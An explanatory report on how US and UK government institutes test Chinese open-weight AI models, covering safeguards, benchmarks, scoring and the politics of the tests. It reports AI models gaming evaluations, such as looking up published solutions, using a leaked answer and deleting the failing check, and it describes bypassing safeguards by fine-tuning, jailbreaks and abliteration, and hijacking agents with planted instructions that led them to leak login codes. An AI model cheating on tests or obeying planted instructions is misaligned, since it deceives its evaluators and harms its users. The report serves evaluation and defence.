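# Government Tests of Rival States' Open-Weight AI Models

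## Open weights and why states test each other's models

Several Chinese companies publish their most capable AI models as files that anyone can download and run. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small testing body within the US Department of Commerce, has evaluated such models since September 2025. It doesn't need permission from the companies or the Chinese government. CAISI calls them PRC models, after the People's Republic of China. The models it has tested come from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. It worked with its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), on one Moonshot model.

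### What a download allows

A large language model turns text into numbers, passes them through a long series of multiplications and additions, and produces a probability for each fragment of text that might come next. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers it multiplies by. Developers train the model by adjusting the weights a little at a time, over a vast body of text, to improve its predictions. Almost everything the model has learned is stored in the weights, so anyone who has them and the much shorter program that runs them has the model.

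An open-weight model's developer publishes its weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run and alter it. The hardware requirements can be large. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua (2026) reported in *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* that Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 2.8 terabytes, which a government laboratory has the hardware to run but a hobbyist does not. A closed-weight model stays on the servers of its developer or a licensed host, and outsiders query it over the internet.

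Hadley (2026) points out in *Guardrails Under Test* that the developer of a hosted model can update, restrict or withdraw it and can see who uses it for what, whereas no developer can recall a model file once it is published. Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, considers this loss of control a danger, but it helps a government that wants to examine a rival's model.

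A US official who wanted to know whether a Chinese company's hosted model could help build a weapon would have to send the question to that company, which could log it, infer what Washington worries about, and close the account. If the model's weights are open, the tester can download it and run it on their own hardware, where nobody else sees the questions. A developer can change a hosted model from one day to the next, but a downloaded file stays the same, so the tester can repeat a test a thousand times, return a year later with a better one, or have an ally run the same file as a check. The developer also cannot take the file back. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* notes that halting downloads can slow the spread of a released model but cannot undo the release.

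The tester can also alter the model, which UK AISI's researchers consider especially important. Questioning a model is not enough to show what it could do after someone modifies it. An auditor who holds the weights can retrain the model for a harmful purpose, as an attacker would, and measure the worst case directly. Rudzicz, Pelrine and colleagues, including several UK AISI researchers, also list more open research and testing among the benefits of open weights, but warn that the risks are harder to manage.

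Not every test of a PRC model has had these advantages. On 23 July, the two institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a report from CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Moonshot didn't release the weights until 27 July, so the assessment cannot have relied on the public download, and Moonshot may have been able to watch some of the testing.

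### Safeguards inside the model and around it

Developers use two kinds of safeguards to try to stop their models from helping with crimes and weapons. Model-level safeguards are refusals that the developer trains into the model's weights, so anyone who downloads the weights gets them too. System-level safeguards are filters and monitors that a provider runs around the model, such as programs that screen questions and check answers before the user sees them, and staff who look for suspicious accounts. These do not come with downloaded weights. Some developers do publish a filter alongside an open model, but UK AISI's researchers say that users can trivially disable it and that it is mainly useful for preventing accidents and unsophisticated misuse.

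The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes how developers now layer safeguards across training, deployment and monitoring after deployment, so that the failure of one does less damage. In tests on models protected this way, sophisticated attackers still got past the safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. When someone downloads a model and runs it themselves, the developer's deployment safeguards and monitoring no longer apply, and that person decides whether to replace them.

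The safeguards built into an open-weight model are fragile. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight AI, users can bypass them by fine-tuning the model (training it further on a small set of examples) or by using a jailbreak, a prompt designed to make it answer a request it would otherwise refuse. UK AISI's researchers found that even state-of-the-art training methods meant to resist tampering can be undone in minutes with a few dozen examples. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better. UK AISI, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford found this filtering over ten times more effective against malicious fine-tuning than defences added after training. Filtering works because the model never learns the material, so there is nothing to unlock, but it is difficult to do on the scale of the web, and developers publish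 little about their methods.

Whether a model will refuse a request and whether it is able to carry it out are therefore separate questions for testers. A high refusal rate shows how a downloaded model behaves as released, but is little evidence of how it would behave after an afternoon of retraining.

### CAISI and UK AISI

The British body is older. The UK government set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* calls it the world's first publicly backed institute of its kind. Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, announced its present name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The government's press release that day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists the institute's subjects as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks,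 and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and rules out work on bias and freedom of speech. The institute's partners include the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre.

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its conversion on 3 June 2025 in *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025). Part of its new remit, which covers voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, resembles the British one. The department also told CAISI to assess the capabilities of "U.S. and adversary AI systems", the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition, and to look for backdoors (hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off) and foreign influence in adversaries'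 models. CAISI must also work towards US dominance of international AI standards. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed tracking US–China strategic competition among its focus areas.

UK AISI has no such mandate in its founding documents, but the difference is one of degree, since Kyle also wrote about the democratic world keeping its leadership in AI.

The American body has since changed its name again, from CAISI to CAISSI, after an executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*. The duties listed on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page are nearly word for word those of June 2025. CAISI remains the more useful name here because all the tests of PRC models discussed appeared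 under it.

CAISI is small for so wide a remit. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). In November 2026 it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, and two former officials told the AP that CAISI's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics will shape the findings, while others think that closeness to the president could bring prominence and money.

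### Why Chinese developers publish their weights

The strongest US models are closed. Their developers sell access, and customers who could download a model would have less reason to pay for it. Closed weights also let a developer keep its filters in place and cut off users who break the rules. Some US models are open-weight, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, which CAISI has used as a US point of comparison, but OpenAI's leading models are closed.

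Chinese developers face different constraints because the US restricts exports of advanced chips to China and has blacklisted some Chinese firms. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* argues that open release has worked well under these constraints because it supports innovation in China and lets the models spread abroad without an export licence. Foreign developers then build on these models. Singapore's Sea-Lion and a model by the Japanese laboratory Abeja both use Alibaba's Qwen as their base.

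Beijing promotes open weights in its diplomacy. The state news agency Xinhua says the "closed" Western path leaves the benefits of AI to a few companies and nations, while cheap, downloadable models help poorer countries. It cites figures from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, showing that Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads there over the past year. Xinhua has an obvious interest in promoting this view, but there is unease in Washington too. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) suggests that the American bet on frontier models may be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

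None of these motives involves informing foreign governments, and the supply of weights could shrink if the motives weaken. Homeland Security Newswire reports that Chinese authorities differ on open source. Xi Jinping has encouraged it without conditions, while the planning ministry has tied it to compliance systems and the standards body has begun drafting rules on how developers release open models.

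### DeepSeek R1 and the demand for independent measurement

Before 2025, government testing of advanced AI depended largely on developers' cooperation. Leading companies had agreed to share details of their models with the US institute, and the British institute worked with frontier developers. Then, in January 2025, DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. DeepSeek reported results close to those of o1, a leading OpenAI model at the time.

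R1 posed a practical problem for other governments because their citizens and companies could install it at once, no regulator could have it withdrawn, and its performance figures came from the developer. Downloads of DeepSeek's models on sharing platforms rose by nearly 1,000 percent between January and the end of September 2025, according to *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, NIST's announcement of CAISI's first test of PRC models. CAISI ran the test in response to a presidential plan directing it to study Chinese frontier models.

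The UK had promised such tests earlier. In a statement dated 24 February, which UK Parliament published as *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle credited US companies with leading the way on security risks but said that his institute would test models "wherever they come from, open or closed". He did not name DeepSeek, but he probably had it in mind, since R1 had come out a month before.

### When information about a rival reassures

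In diplomacy, confidence-building measures are steps that lower mistrust between states by making capabilities or intentions easier to read. The classic cases are military. Under the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, the states of the two Cold War blocs agreed to give notice of large manoeuvres, so that nobody would mistake an exercise for an invasion.

Giving notice is deliberate disclosure, as when AI companies agreed to share details of their models with the US institute. Unintended transparency is information about a state's AI that others gain from a release made for commercial or scientific reasons. For example, Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0 in March 2026 as Japan's largest model, with some funding from a government programme, and people who inspected its configuration files found that it was built on DeepSeek V3. A foreign laboratory can learn far more from the published weights of a PRC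 model, though no one in China set out to disclose that information.

Information of either sort reassures only if it is hard to fake. A ministry can easily announce that its country's AI is harmless, but foreign testers can put questions to an open-weight model that its maker has not seen, although these might miss a backdoor. The information must also bear on what the other side fears. A government worried about cyber-attacks would learn little from a school mathematics score, but it would learn something from ExploitBench, a benchmark in the Kimi K3 assessment that measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Finally, the receiver has to believe the information. Officials who assume that China keeps its best systems back will treat a weak result as a decoy and a strong one as the minimum of what China can do.

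Observers disagree about whether tests of PRC models meet these conditions. One view is that Washington runs the tests for competitive advantage, to show that Chinese models are inferior or unsafe and to steer buyers towards American ones. Another is that the tests reassure, because measuring a rival's models instead of guessing at their abilities makes either state less likely to race out of a mistaken belief that the other is ahead. A third is that they cause alarm, by documenting how fast a rival is catching up or by revealing dangerous abilities in published models that nobody can withdraw. Which view is most convincing depends on whether the comparisons are accurate and fair, how much a published model reveals about the systems a state keeps to itself, whether China can examine American models in return, and what governments and developers have done with the results.

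## How a government tests a model it has downloaded

CAISI describes its procedure most fully in the appendices to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). GLM-5.2 is a large language model from Z.ai, a Beijing company that researchers from Tsinghua University founded in 2019. Z.ai published the weights on 16 June 2026. CAISI completed the assessment on 8 July and released it on 17 July. It had tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, in much the same way in April.

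### Setting up the model

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on rented cloud servers under its control. It did not test the model through Z.ai's service or other companies that host it. Hosts can add filters or instructions, and CAISI warns that tests run through them could give different results, especially on safeguards and security. CAISI could not download the closed-weight American models it used for comparison, so it queried those through cloud services.

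A tester also has to choose which version of the weights to run, because some versions store them more precisely than others. The full version of GLM-5.2 uses 16 bits for each weight (FP16), and a compressed version uses eight (FP8). Rounding the weights this way (quantisation) halves the memory they take up but can make the model's answers slightly worse. CAISI ran the FP8 version because Z.ai seems to serve that one to its customers.

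A model's scores also depend on its settings and the prompts it is given. Temperature controls how random the choice of each fragment of text is, and context length is the amount of text the model can take in at once. CAISI used the values that Z.ai recommends and set the model to reason at maximum length. In the mathematics tests, it also used a prompt from Z.ai that tells the model to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Test scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without the prompt.

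CAISI then checked the installation by running GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. Z.ai had already published the model's scores on both. CAISI reproduced those scores, which suggested that it had configured the model correctly and that the compression had barely reduced its performance.

Wrong settings can greatly lower a model's test score. When Japan's AI Safety Institute first tested Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on the hacking benchmark ExploitBench, the model averaged 0.61 points out of 16, well below the 2.80 of its predecessor, GLM-5.2, the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reported in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超*. The institute found in its logs that GLM-5.3 had never submitted any work for grading on 32 of the 41 tasks. It changed three settings, which governed whether the model had access to its earlier reasoning and whether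 its reasoning mode was explicitly on. GLM-5.3 then averaged 8.34 points and GLM-5.2 averaged 3.37. The institute could not tell which of the three changes had raised the scores.

CAISI's check might have missed this fault. The questions in GPQA-Diamond and AIME need one answer each, whereas the Japanese institute's trouble seems to have arisen over long series of exchanges. Following Z.ai's advice on settings probably protected CAISI better, since the advice covered how to preserve the model's reasoning from one step to the next.

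### The agent scaffold and the token budget

A model can answer an exam question in one reply, but it needs many steps to repair a program or break into a network. For these longer tasks, the tester needs a scaffold, a program that connects the model to a computer. CAISI uses the ReAct agent (short for "reasoning and acting") in Inspect, UK AISI's testing software. The scaffold gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as a command line. The model writes its reasoning and a command, and the scaffold runs the command and adds the output to the conversation. They repeat this until the model submits an answer or uses up its budget.

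CAISI gives every model essentially the same scaffold so that differences in the scores come from the models, but some models do better with their own developer's tools. In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could run code of its choice on one target when it used OpenAI's own command-line tool, but fell just short of this with the uniform scaffold.

Testers also need to hold every model to the same limit on effort, since most models do better when they can try for longer. CAISI sets this limit in weighted tokens. A token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. Output tokens, which the model writes, count in full. Unique input tokens, the new material that the model reads, count at 23 percent. Total input tokens count at 2 percent. This total is usually very large because the scaffold resends the whole conversation to the model at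 every step.

Suppose that an agent takes 100 steps, in which it writes 100,000 tokens and reads 200,000 tokens of new material. By the end the conversation is 300,000 tokens long. On average the scaffold sends back about half of that at each step, or 150,000 tokens, which comes to 15 million over the whole run. The charge is:

100,000 × 1.00 + 200,000 × 0.23 + 15,000,000 × 0.02 = 100,000 + 46,000 + 300,000 = 446,000 weighted tokens

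This run would just fit within the 500,000 weighted tokens that CAISI allows for each task in SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair. CAISI allows 1 million for its harder programming and hacking tasks. If the agent continued at the same rate for another 100 steps, its output and the new text it read would double, but its total input would quadruple to 60 million tokens, and its weighted total would rise to about 1.49 million. Weighted token use therefore grows faster than the number of steps, which gives an advantage to models that need few steps.

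The weights for new input, repeated input and output look like a rough average of commercial prices. CAISI's (2026) evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro lists what developers charge. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, new input costs about 17 percent as much as output, and repeated input costs under 2 percent as much. DeepSeek's ratios are 50 percent and 0.4 percent. CAISI uses the same weights for every model, which avoids giving more effort to models from companies that charge less.

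Lee and Brumley had the same worry and chose a simpler limit for ExploitBench. They allow 300 turns, where a turn is one round of reasoning plus one use of a tool. They argue that a limit in dollars would penalise models with expensive tokens, and that a limit in hours would penalise models whose provider was slow that day. In another benchmark, which had a two-hour limit, some models got about eight times as many turns as others. CAISI kept the 300-turn limit when it ran ExploitBench on GLM-5.2.

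UK AISI counts plain tokens and allows far more of them on long tasks. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it gave models five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and up to 100 million tokens for each attack on a simulated network. Even the long runs are affordable, since UK AISI estimates that 100 million tokens cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at advertised prices.

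### Public and held-out benchmarks

The simplest tests are exams. GPQA-Diamond is multiple-choice, and FrontierScience contains problems from science olympiads. CAISI also uses three sets of problems from high-school mathematics competitions, but these are now of little use for assessing the strongest models because nearly all of them score above 95 percent. In SWE-bench Verified, a more practical test, models try to repair 489 real faults from open-source software projects, and a program checks each repair by running tests on the code.

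All of these are public, so a model may have met the questions or answers in its training data, and a high score could reflect memory. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security, looked for this when it had GLM-5.3 search open-source code for flaws the company had planted. Help Net Security (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that memorised code contributed to roughly 80 percent of the successful runs Irregular examined. In some runs the memorised code gave the model an early clue, while in others it only supported a finding the model had already reached. Irregular saw the same behaviour in closed models. Cutting off internet access does not prevent this, because the memorised code is stored in the model's weights.

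A held-out benchmark avoids most of this problem because its questions are not public. CAISI built one called PortBench, in which the model must rewrite a working command-line tool in a different programming language. CAISI then runs hidden tests on the new version and reports the highest share of tests passed. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI also used the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning from the ARC Prize Foundation, though a few outsiders may have seen those tasks.

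The choice of benchmarks can also bias a comparison. CAISI says it committed to the whole set for V4 Pro in advance, so it could not drop tests after seeing the results. But CAISI chose the set itself, and critics dispute how fair such comparisons are.

Models can also find answers during the test itself. In November 2025, CAISI published examples of cheating that it had found by using a language model to search its logs and having people check the results. Some came from Cybench, an older hacking benchmark whose tasks come from past competitions. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved three of these tasks by finding a contestant's published solution online, and its predecessor o3 solved one that way. CAISI had also accidentally left a Cybench answer in a configuration file, and agents found it. In other cases the agent satisfied the grading program without doing the task. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's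 o4-mini passed five tasks by tricks such as removing the check that had exposed the fault. CAISI found that successful cheating was relatively rare on most of its benchmarks and that attempts were much more common, but a tester who looks only at the final scores would miss both.

### Tests of hacking ability

Capture-the-flag tasks are puzzles from competitions for human hackers. The contestant has to break into a deliberately vulnerable program, or study a suspicious file, to find a secret string called the flag. The tasks are easy to grade because the submitted string is either right or wrong. CAISI's version, CTF-Archive, contains 285 difficult challenges from a training platform that Arizona State University developed, and CAISI reports the percentage a model solves. The benchmark is public, so a model's memory of the challenges could affect these scores too.

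ExploitBench shows how far a model got before it failed, which a capture-the-flag score does not. Each of its 41 tasks concerns a known flaw in V8, the component of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model receives the flawed version of V8 and the fix, and has to build the most powerful attack it can from the flaw. Lee and Brumley divide the work into 16 abilities in five tiers. The lowest tier is reaching the faulty code, and the highest includes making the target run code of the attacker's choice. A grading program runs each submission to see what it does, so a plausible description of an attack gets no credit.

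CAISI reports the percentage of the available abilities that a model demonstrated. Even with automatic grading, the result depends on how many attempts the model gets. CAISI's published figure for GLM-5.3 is about 9.8 points out of 16 and the Japanese institute's is 8.34, but 日本時事新聞 notes that CAISI counted the best of three attempts at each task, while the Japanese institute made one.

ExploitBench is a limited guide to real attacks. The model attacks V8 without the other defences of a complete browser. The flaws are also already known, so a good score does not show that a model could find a new one.

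Simulated networks test whether a model can keep an attack going. One of them, "The Last Ones", is a copy of a small corporate network with about 20 machines. The attacker starts with a foothold inside the network and has to steal data from a protected database. The attack has 32 steps, each of which depends on earlier ones, and UK AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones. During a run, software condenses the older parts of the conversation because the full text would outgrow what a model can take in.

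UK AISI runs each model ten times and reports the average number of steps it completed. In the joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and NIST reported that it finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. The network is easier to attack than a well-run company's would be. Nobody is defending it, the attacker faces no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers made sure there is a way through. UK AISI adds that when a model stalls, the record does not show whether it lacked the hacking skill for that step or lost track of a long plan.

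### Hijacking and harmful requests

Other tests measure whether an attacker could make the model act against its user. In agent hijacking, an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email, so that the agent does the attacker's task instead of the user's. CAISI tests this with HijackEval, a private benchmark that simulates an office. The agent works with invented emails, calendar entries and documents, some of which contain planted instructions. CAISI records whether the agent carries out the malicious task in part or in full.

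For GLM-5.2, CAISI used 31 publicly known attacks, four malicious tasks and three places to hide the instructions. It picked the most effective attack for each model and situation on one set of scenarios, much as a real attacker would, then measured the success rate on another. The separate sets matter because, with 31 attacks to choose from, one could look effective on the first set by luck. CAISI also used an automated system that searches for new attacks tailored to each model, but tested it on only one malicious task and one hiding place, with five independent searches per model.

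Some tests measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. CAISI's cyber set has 30 requests, each with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose, because a security professional might have good reason to ask many of the same questions. CAISI first makes each request plainly, then repeats it with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks works best on that model. Another language model judges whether each answer fully complies. CAISI also counts relevant keywords in the answers, because a jailbroken model can agree to help but give a vague or useless answer. For a similar private set of sensitive biology questions, CAISI measures compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a high score is weak evidence that the model would help anyone make a weapon.

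A model may refuse an openly malicious question and still help when the same work appears as an ordinary technical task. To test for this, CAISI ran the models on ten ExploitBench tasks and counted how many messages each model completed before it refused or a filter blocked it.

### Which safeguards are on

The settings for safeguards depend on what CAISI wants to measure.

| Kind of test | Closed US models | Open-weight PRC models |
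|---|---|---|
| Capability | Model-level safeguards on, system-level safeguards off | Model-level safeguards on, no system-level safeguards |
| Hijacking and harmful requests | Both on, as in the version the public can use | Model-level safeguards on, no system-level safeguards |

In a capability test, a blocked answer counts as a failure even if the model could have done the task. CAISI therefore used versions of the American models with the external filters disabled. Outsiders cannot ordinarily switch these filters off, so CAISI presumably needed the developers' cooperation. It did not need this for GLM-5.2 because the download came without such filters.

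The other tests measure how the model behaves in use. CAISI tested the American models with their filters on, because their users cannot avoid them. It added no filters to the PRC models, because someone who runs a downloaded copy does not have to add any. The comparison is realistic for that user, but it is between a complete commercial service and a model without added filters. Z.ai's own hosted service might have filters that CAISI did not test.

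CAISI did not test any model whose refusals had been removed, for example by abliteration, which edits the weights so that the model stops refusing. It therefore treats its results on harmful requests as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse an open-weight model. Refusals can also lower capability scores. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused UK AISI's hacking tasks, and UK AISI got past these refusals by asking again a few times. UK AISI did no special work to get the best performance from the open models, and thinks its results slightly underestimate them for that reason.

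### Putting the scores on one scale

These tests give CAISI percentage scores from very different benchmarks. CAISI combines them using Item Response Theory rather than averaging them, because an average would treat easy and hard tests alike and not every model has taken every test. Educational researchers developed the theory to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. *Methodology*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, explains that it makes students comparable even when they took different exams. Epoch AI uses the theory for its own index of AI capability.

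CAISI uses the simplest version, the one-parameter model:

p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the probability that an AI model solves a task, θ (theta) is the model's ability, and δ (delta) is the task's difficulty. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If ability equals difficulty, x is zero and the model has an even chance of solving the task. The probability approaches 1 as ability rises above difficulty and approaches 0 as ability falls below it.

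The formula is simpler in terms of odds, which are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. The odds that a model solves a task are e^(θ − δ). The ratio of two models' odds on the same task depends only on the difference in their abilities, because the task's difficulty cancels out. CAISI scales ability so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds, the same convention as in Elo ratings for chess players. A lead of d points multiplies the odds by 10^(d/400).

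CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 a score of 999, and GPT-5.5 a score of 1260. Take a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, so that its odds are 1 to 1. Opus 4.6 is 199 points ahead, and 10^(199/400) is about 3.14. Odds of 3.14 to 1 correspond to a probability of 3.14/4.14, or about 76 percent. GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead, which gives odds of about 14.1 to 1 and a probability of about 93 percent. The same calculation works for easier and harder tasks:

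| V4 Pro's chance of success | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 61% |
| 50% | 76% | 93% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% |

The same lead in points can thus make a large practical difference on hard tasks and almost none on easy ones.

The scores also have 95 percent margins of error, 28 points either way for V4 Pro and 27 for Opus 4.6. If the two errors are independent, the true gap is probably between about 160 and 238 points, and Opus 4.6's 76 percent could be anywhere from about 72 to 80 percent.

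The abilities and the difficulties are both unknown at the start, so a computer searches for the values that best fit the whole table of results. For GLM-5.2, the table covered 35 models and 15 benchmarks. CAISI keeps results from older benchmarks in the table so that it can place older models on the same scale as new ones. The method can also estimate missing results. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the CTF-Archive tasks and used those results to estimate a score of 32 percent on the full set. In its report AI 800-3, NIST tested a related family of statistical models on results from 22 language models and found that the statistical models measured uncertainty more efficiently than existing methods that don't use such models.

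A single number for ability hides differences between subjects. V4 Pro scored 97 percent on one of the mathematics tests, close to GPT-5.5's 100 percent, but only 44 percent on PortBench, where GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. The overall score depends on how much each subject counts. For V4 Pro, CAISI gave equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. A government that cared mainly about cyber-attacks would want different weights, and CAISI does calculate a separate cyber score. The formula also counts each task as either solved or failed, whereas PortBench and ExploitBench give partial credit. CAISI does not explain in either appendix how it handles this, though it has promised a fuller account of the method.

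### From a score to a lag in months

To express score differences as time, CAISI plots each model's score against its release date. It then fits a straight line through each country's frontier models, meaning those that scored higher than every earlier model from the same country. The lines begin with OpenAI's o1, which DeepSeek's R1 rivalled, because frontier models began to reason step by step at that point. A PRC model's capability lag is the time between the date when the American line reached that model's score and the model's release.

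Suppose, as an invented example, that the American line stands at 1200 in April and rises by 50 points a month. A PRC model that scores 800 that month is 400 points behind, which is a lag of eight months. If the line rose by only 40 points a month, the same gap would be a lag of ten months. The lag in months therefore depends on how fast American models are improving as well as on how good the PRC model is. CAISI's actual estimate for V4 Pro was also about eight months.

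A more direct method is to look for an earlier American model with a similar score. UK AISI does this for hacking ability. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which came out four months before it, on short tasks, but only matched Opus 4.5, which came out nearly seven months before it, on a simulated network called "The Last Ones". UK AISI reported the gap as four to seven months, but it treats the longer figure as weaker evidence because it has many short tasks and few simulated networks.

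CAISI's charts show two kinds of uncertainty. The bar around each model shows how precisely the tests measured that model. Kimi K3 has an unusually long bar because CAISI and UK AISI based its score on ExploitBench alone. The shaded band around each trend line shows how far the line could plausibly move. This 95 percent Working–Hotelling band covers the whole line at once, and CAISI rejects any straight line that leaves it at any point. Individual models can fall outside the band because it describes uncertainty in the trend, not the spread of models around the trend.

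Such bands are narrowest near the middle of the data and widen towards the ends. The newest models, whose lag readers most want to know, are at one end, so the line is least certain there. On the invented line above, an uncertainty of 100 points either way would turn an eight-month lag into a range of six to ten months. The band also depends on progress following a straight line. In April 2026, UK AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in hacking ability, from GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and it warns that its measured gap does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

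## The view that the tests serve rivalry

A government can gain an advantage from a test without falsifying anything, because it chooses which country's models to test, which faults to look for and how to announce the results. The best evidence for the view that CAISI's tests serve rivalry comes from its first report on PRC models, which covered DeepSeek and came out on 30 September 2025, and from the presidential plan that called for it.

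### The mandate

The White House issued the plan, titled *Winning the Race*, on 23 July 2025. Its introduction, reprinted in *Noteworthy* (2025), an annotated version from the Washington think tank CNAS, opens with the claim that the United States is in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The defence news site Breaking Defense read the plan as treating AI as a winner-take-all competition, with China as the main adversary.

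The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* gave CAISI two tasks that concern Chinese models. One is to study how far they align with "Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship", and to publish evaluations "as appropriate". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that this work clearly targets the increasingly popular Chinese models. In the same chapter, on free speech and American values, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity programmes and climate change from its framework for managing AI risks. CSET noted that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation. Still, the administration wanted NIST to drop misinformation as a general concern while CAISI looked for one foreign party's version of it.

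The plan also addresses political slant in American models, by allowing federal agencies to buy language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias". This is a condition on suppliers, but CAISI has no corresponding duty to test American models for American talking points and publish their scores.

The other task is to look for security weaknesses, backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI systems that Americans use. The Commerce Department had already given CAISI largely the same task in June. The plan also has CAISI test leading American models for national security risks, but in partnership with their developers and without any instruction to publish the results.

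The surrounding chapter is about winning foreign customers. It sets up a programme to export American chips, models and applications together to allied countries, and calls failing to meet their demand "an unforced error" that would send those countries to America's rivals. Elsewhere in the plan, the White House says it wants American open-weight models to become global standards because of their "geostrategic value". DeepSeek's models were an obstacle to both aims, so the office that would judge them was working under a plan that also aimed to draw customers away from them.

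### The DeepSeek report

CAISI tested three DeepSeek models: R1, its later version R1-0528, and the newer V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and open-weight gpt-oss, and with Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, of which 13 measured performance and the others included tests of security and political slant. CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights. DeepSeek released another model, V3.2-Exp, the same week, and Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) suggested that this might make some of the results moot.

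The best American model beat V3.1, DeepSeek's best, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where NIST reported that the American model solved over 20 percent more tasks. CAISI published scores for most of the same models again that December, when it tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. Those scores can be used to compare DeepSeek's best model with the American model that people can also download, a comparison missing from the September headline.

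| Benchmark (percent solved) | Better of GPT-5 and Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 |
| MMMLU (knowledge in several languages) | 87.7 | 77.7 | 82.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
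| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.3 | 86.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

"Over 20 percent more" seems to be a ratio. On SWE-bench Verified, the best American model solved 66.7 percent of the tasks and V3.1 solved 54.8 percent, a difference of about 12 percentage points, which means the American model solved 22 percent more tasks. Measured as a ratio, the American lead was 84 percent on Cybench and barely 1 percent in general knowledge.

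V3.1 did better than gpt-oss on six of the eight benchmarks and worse only on the two hacking tests. By CAISI's own numbers, a company that wanted the strongest model overall in autumn 2025 had good reason to choose an American one. The choice was much harder for a company that needed to run the model on its own machines.

The security results were worse for DeepSeek. In the hijacking tests, agents that used R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow the attacker's instructions as agents that used American frontier models. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details. The ratio does not seem to come from comparing two tiny rates. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reported that in one test R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes 37 percent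 of the time, against 4 percent for the American models.

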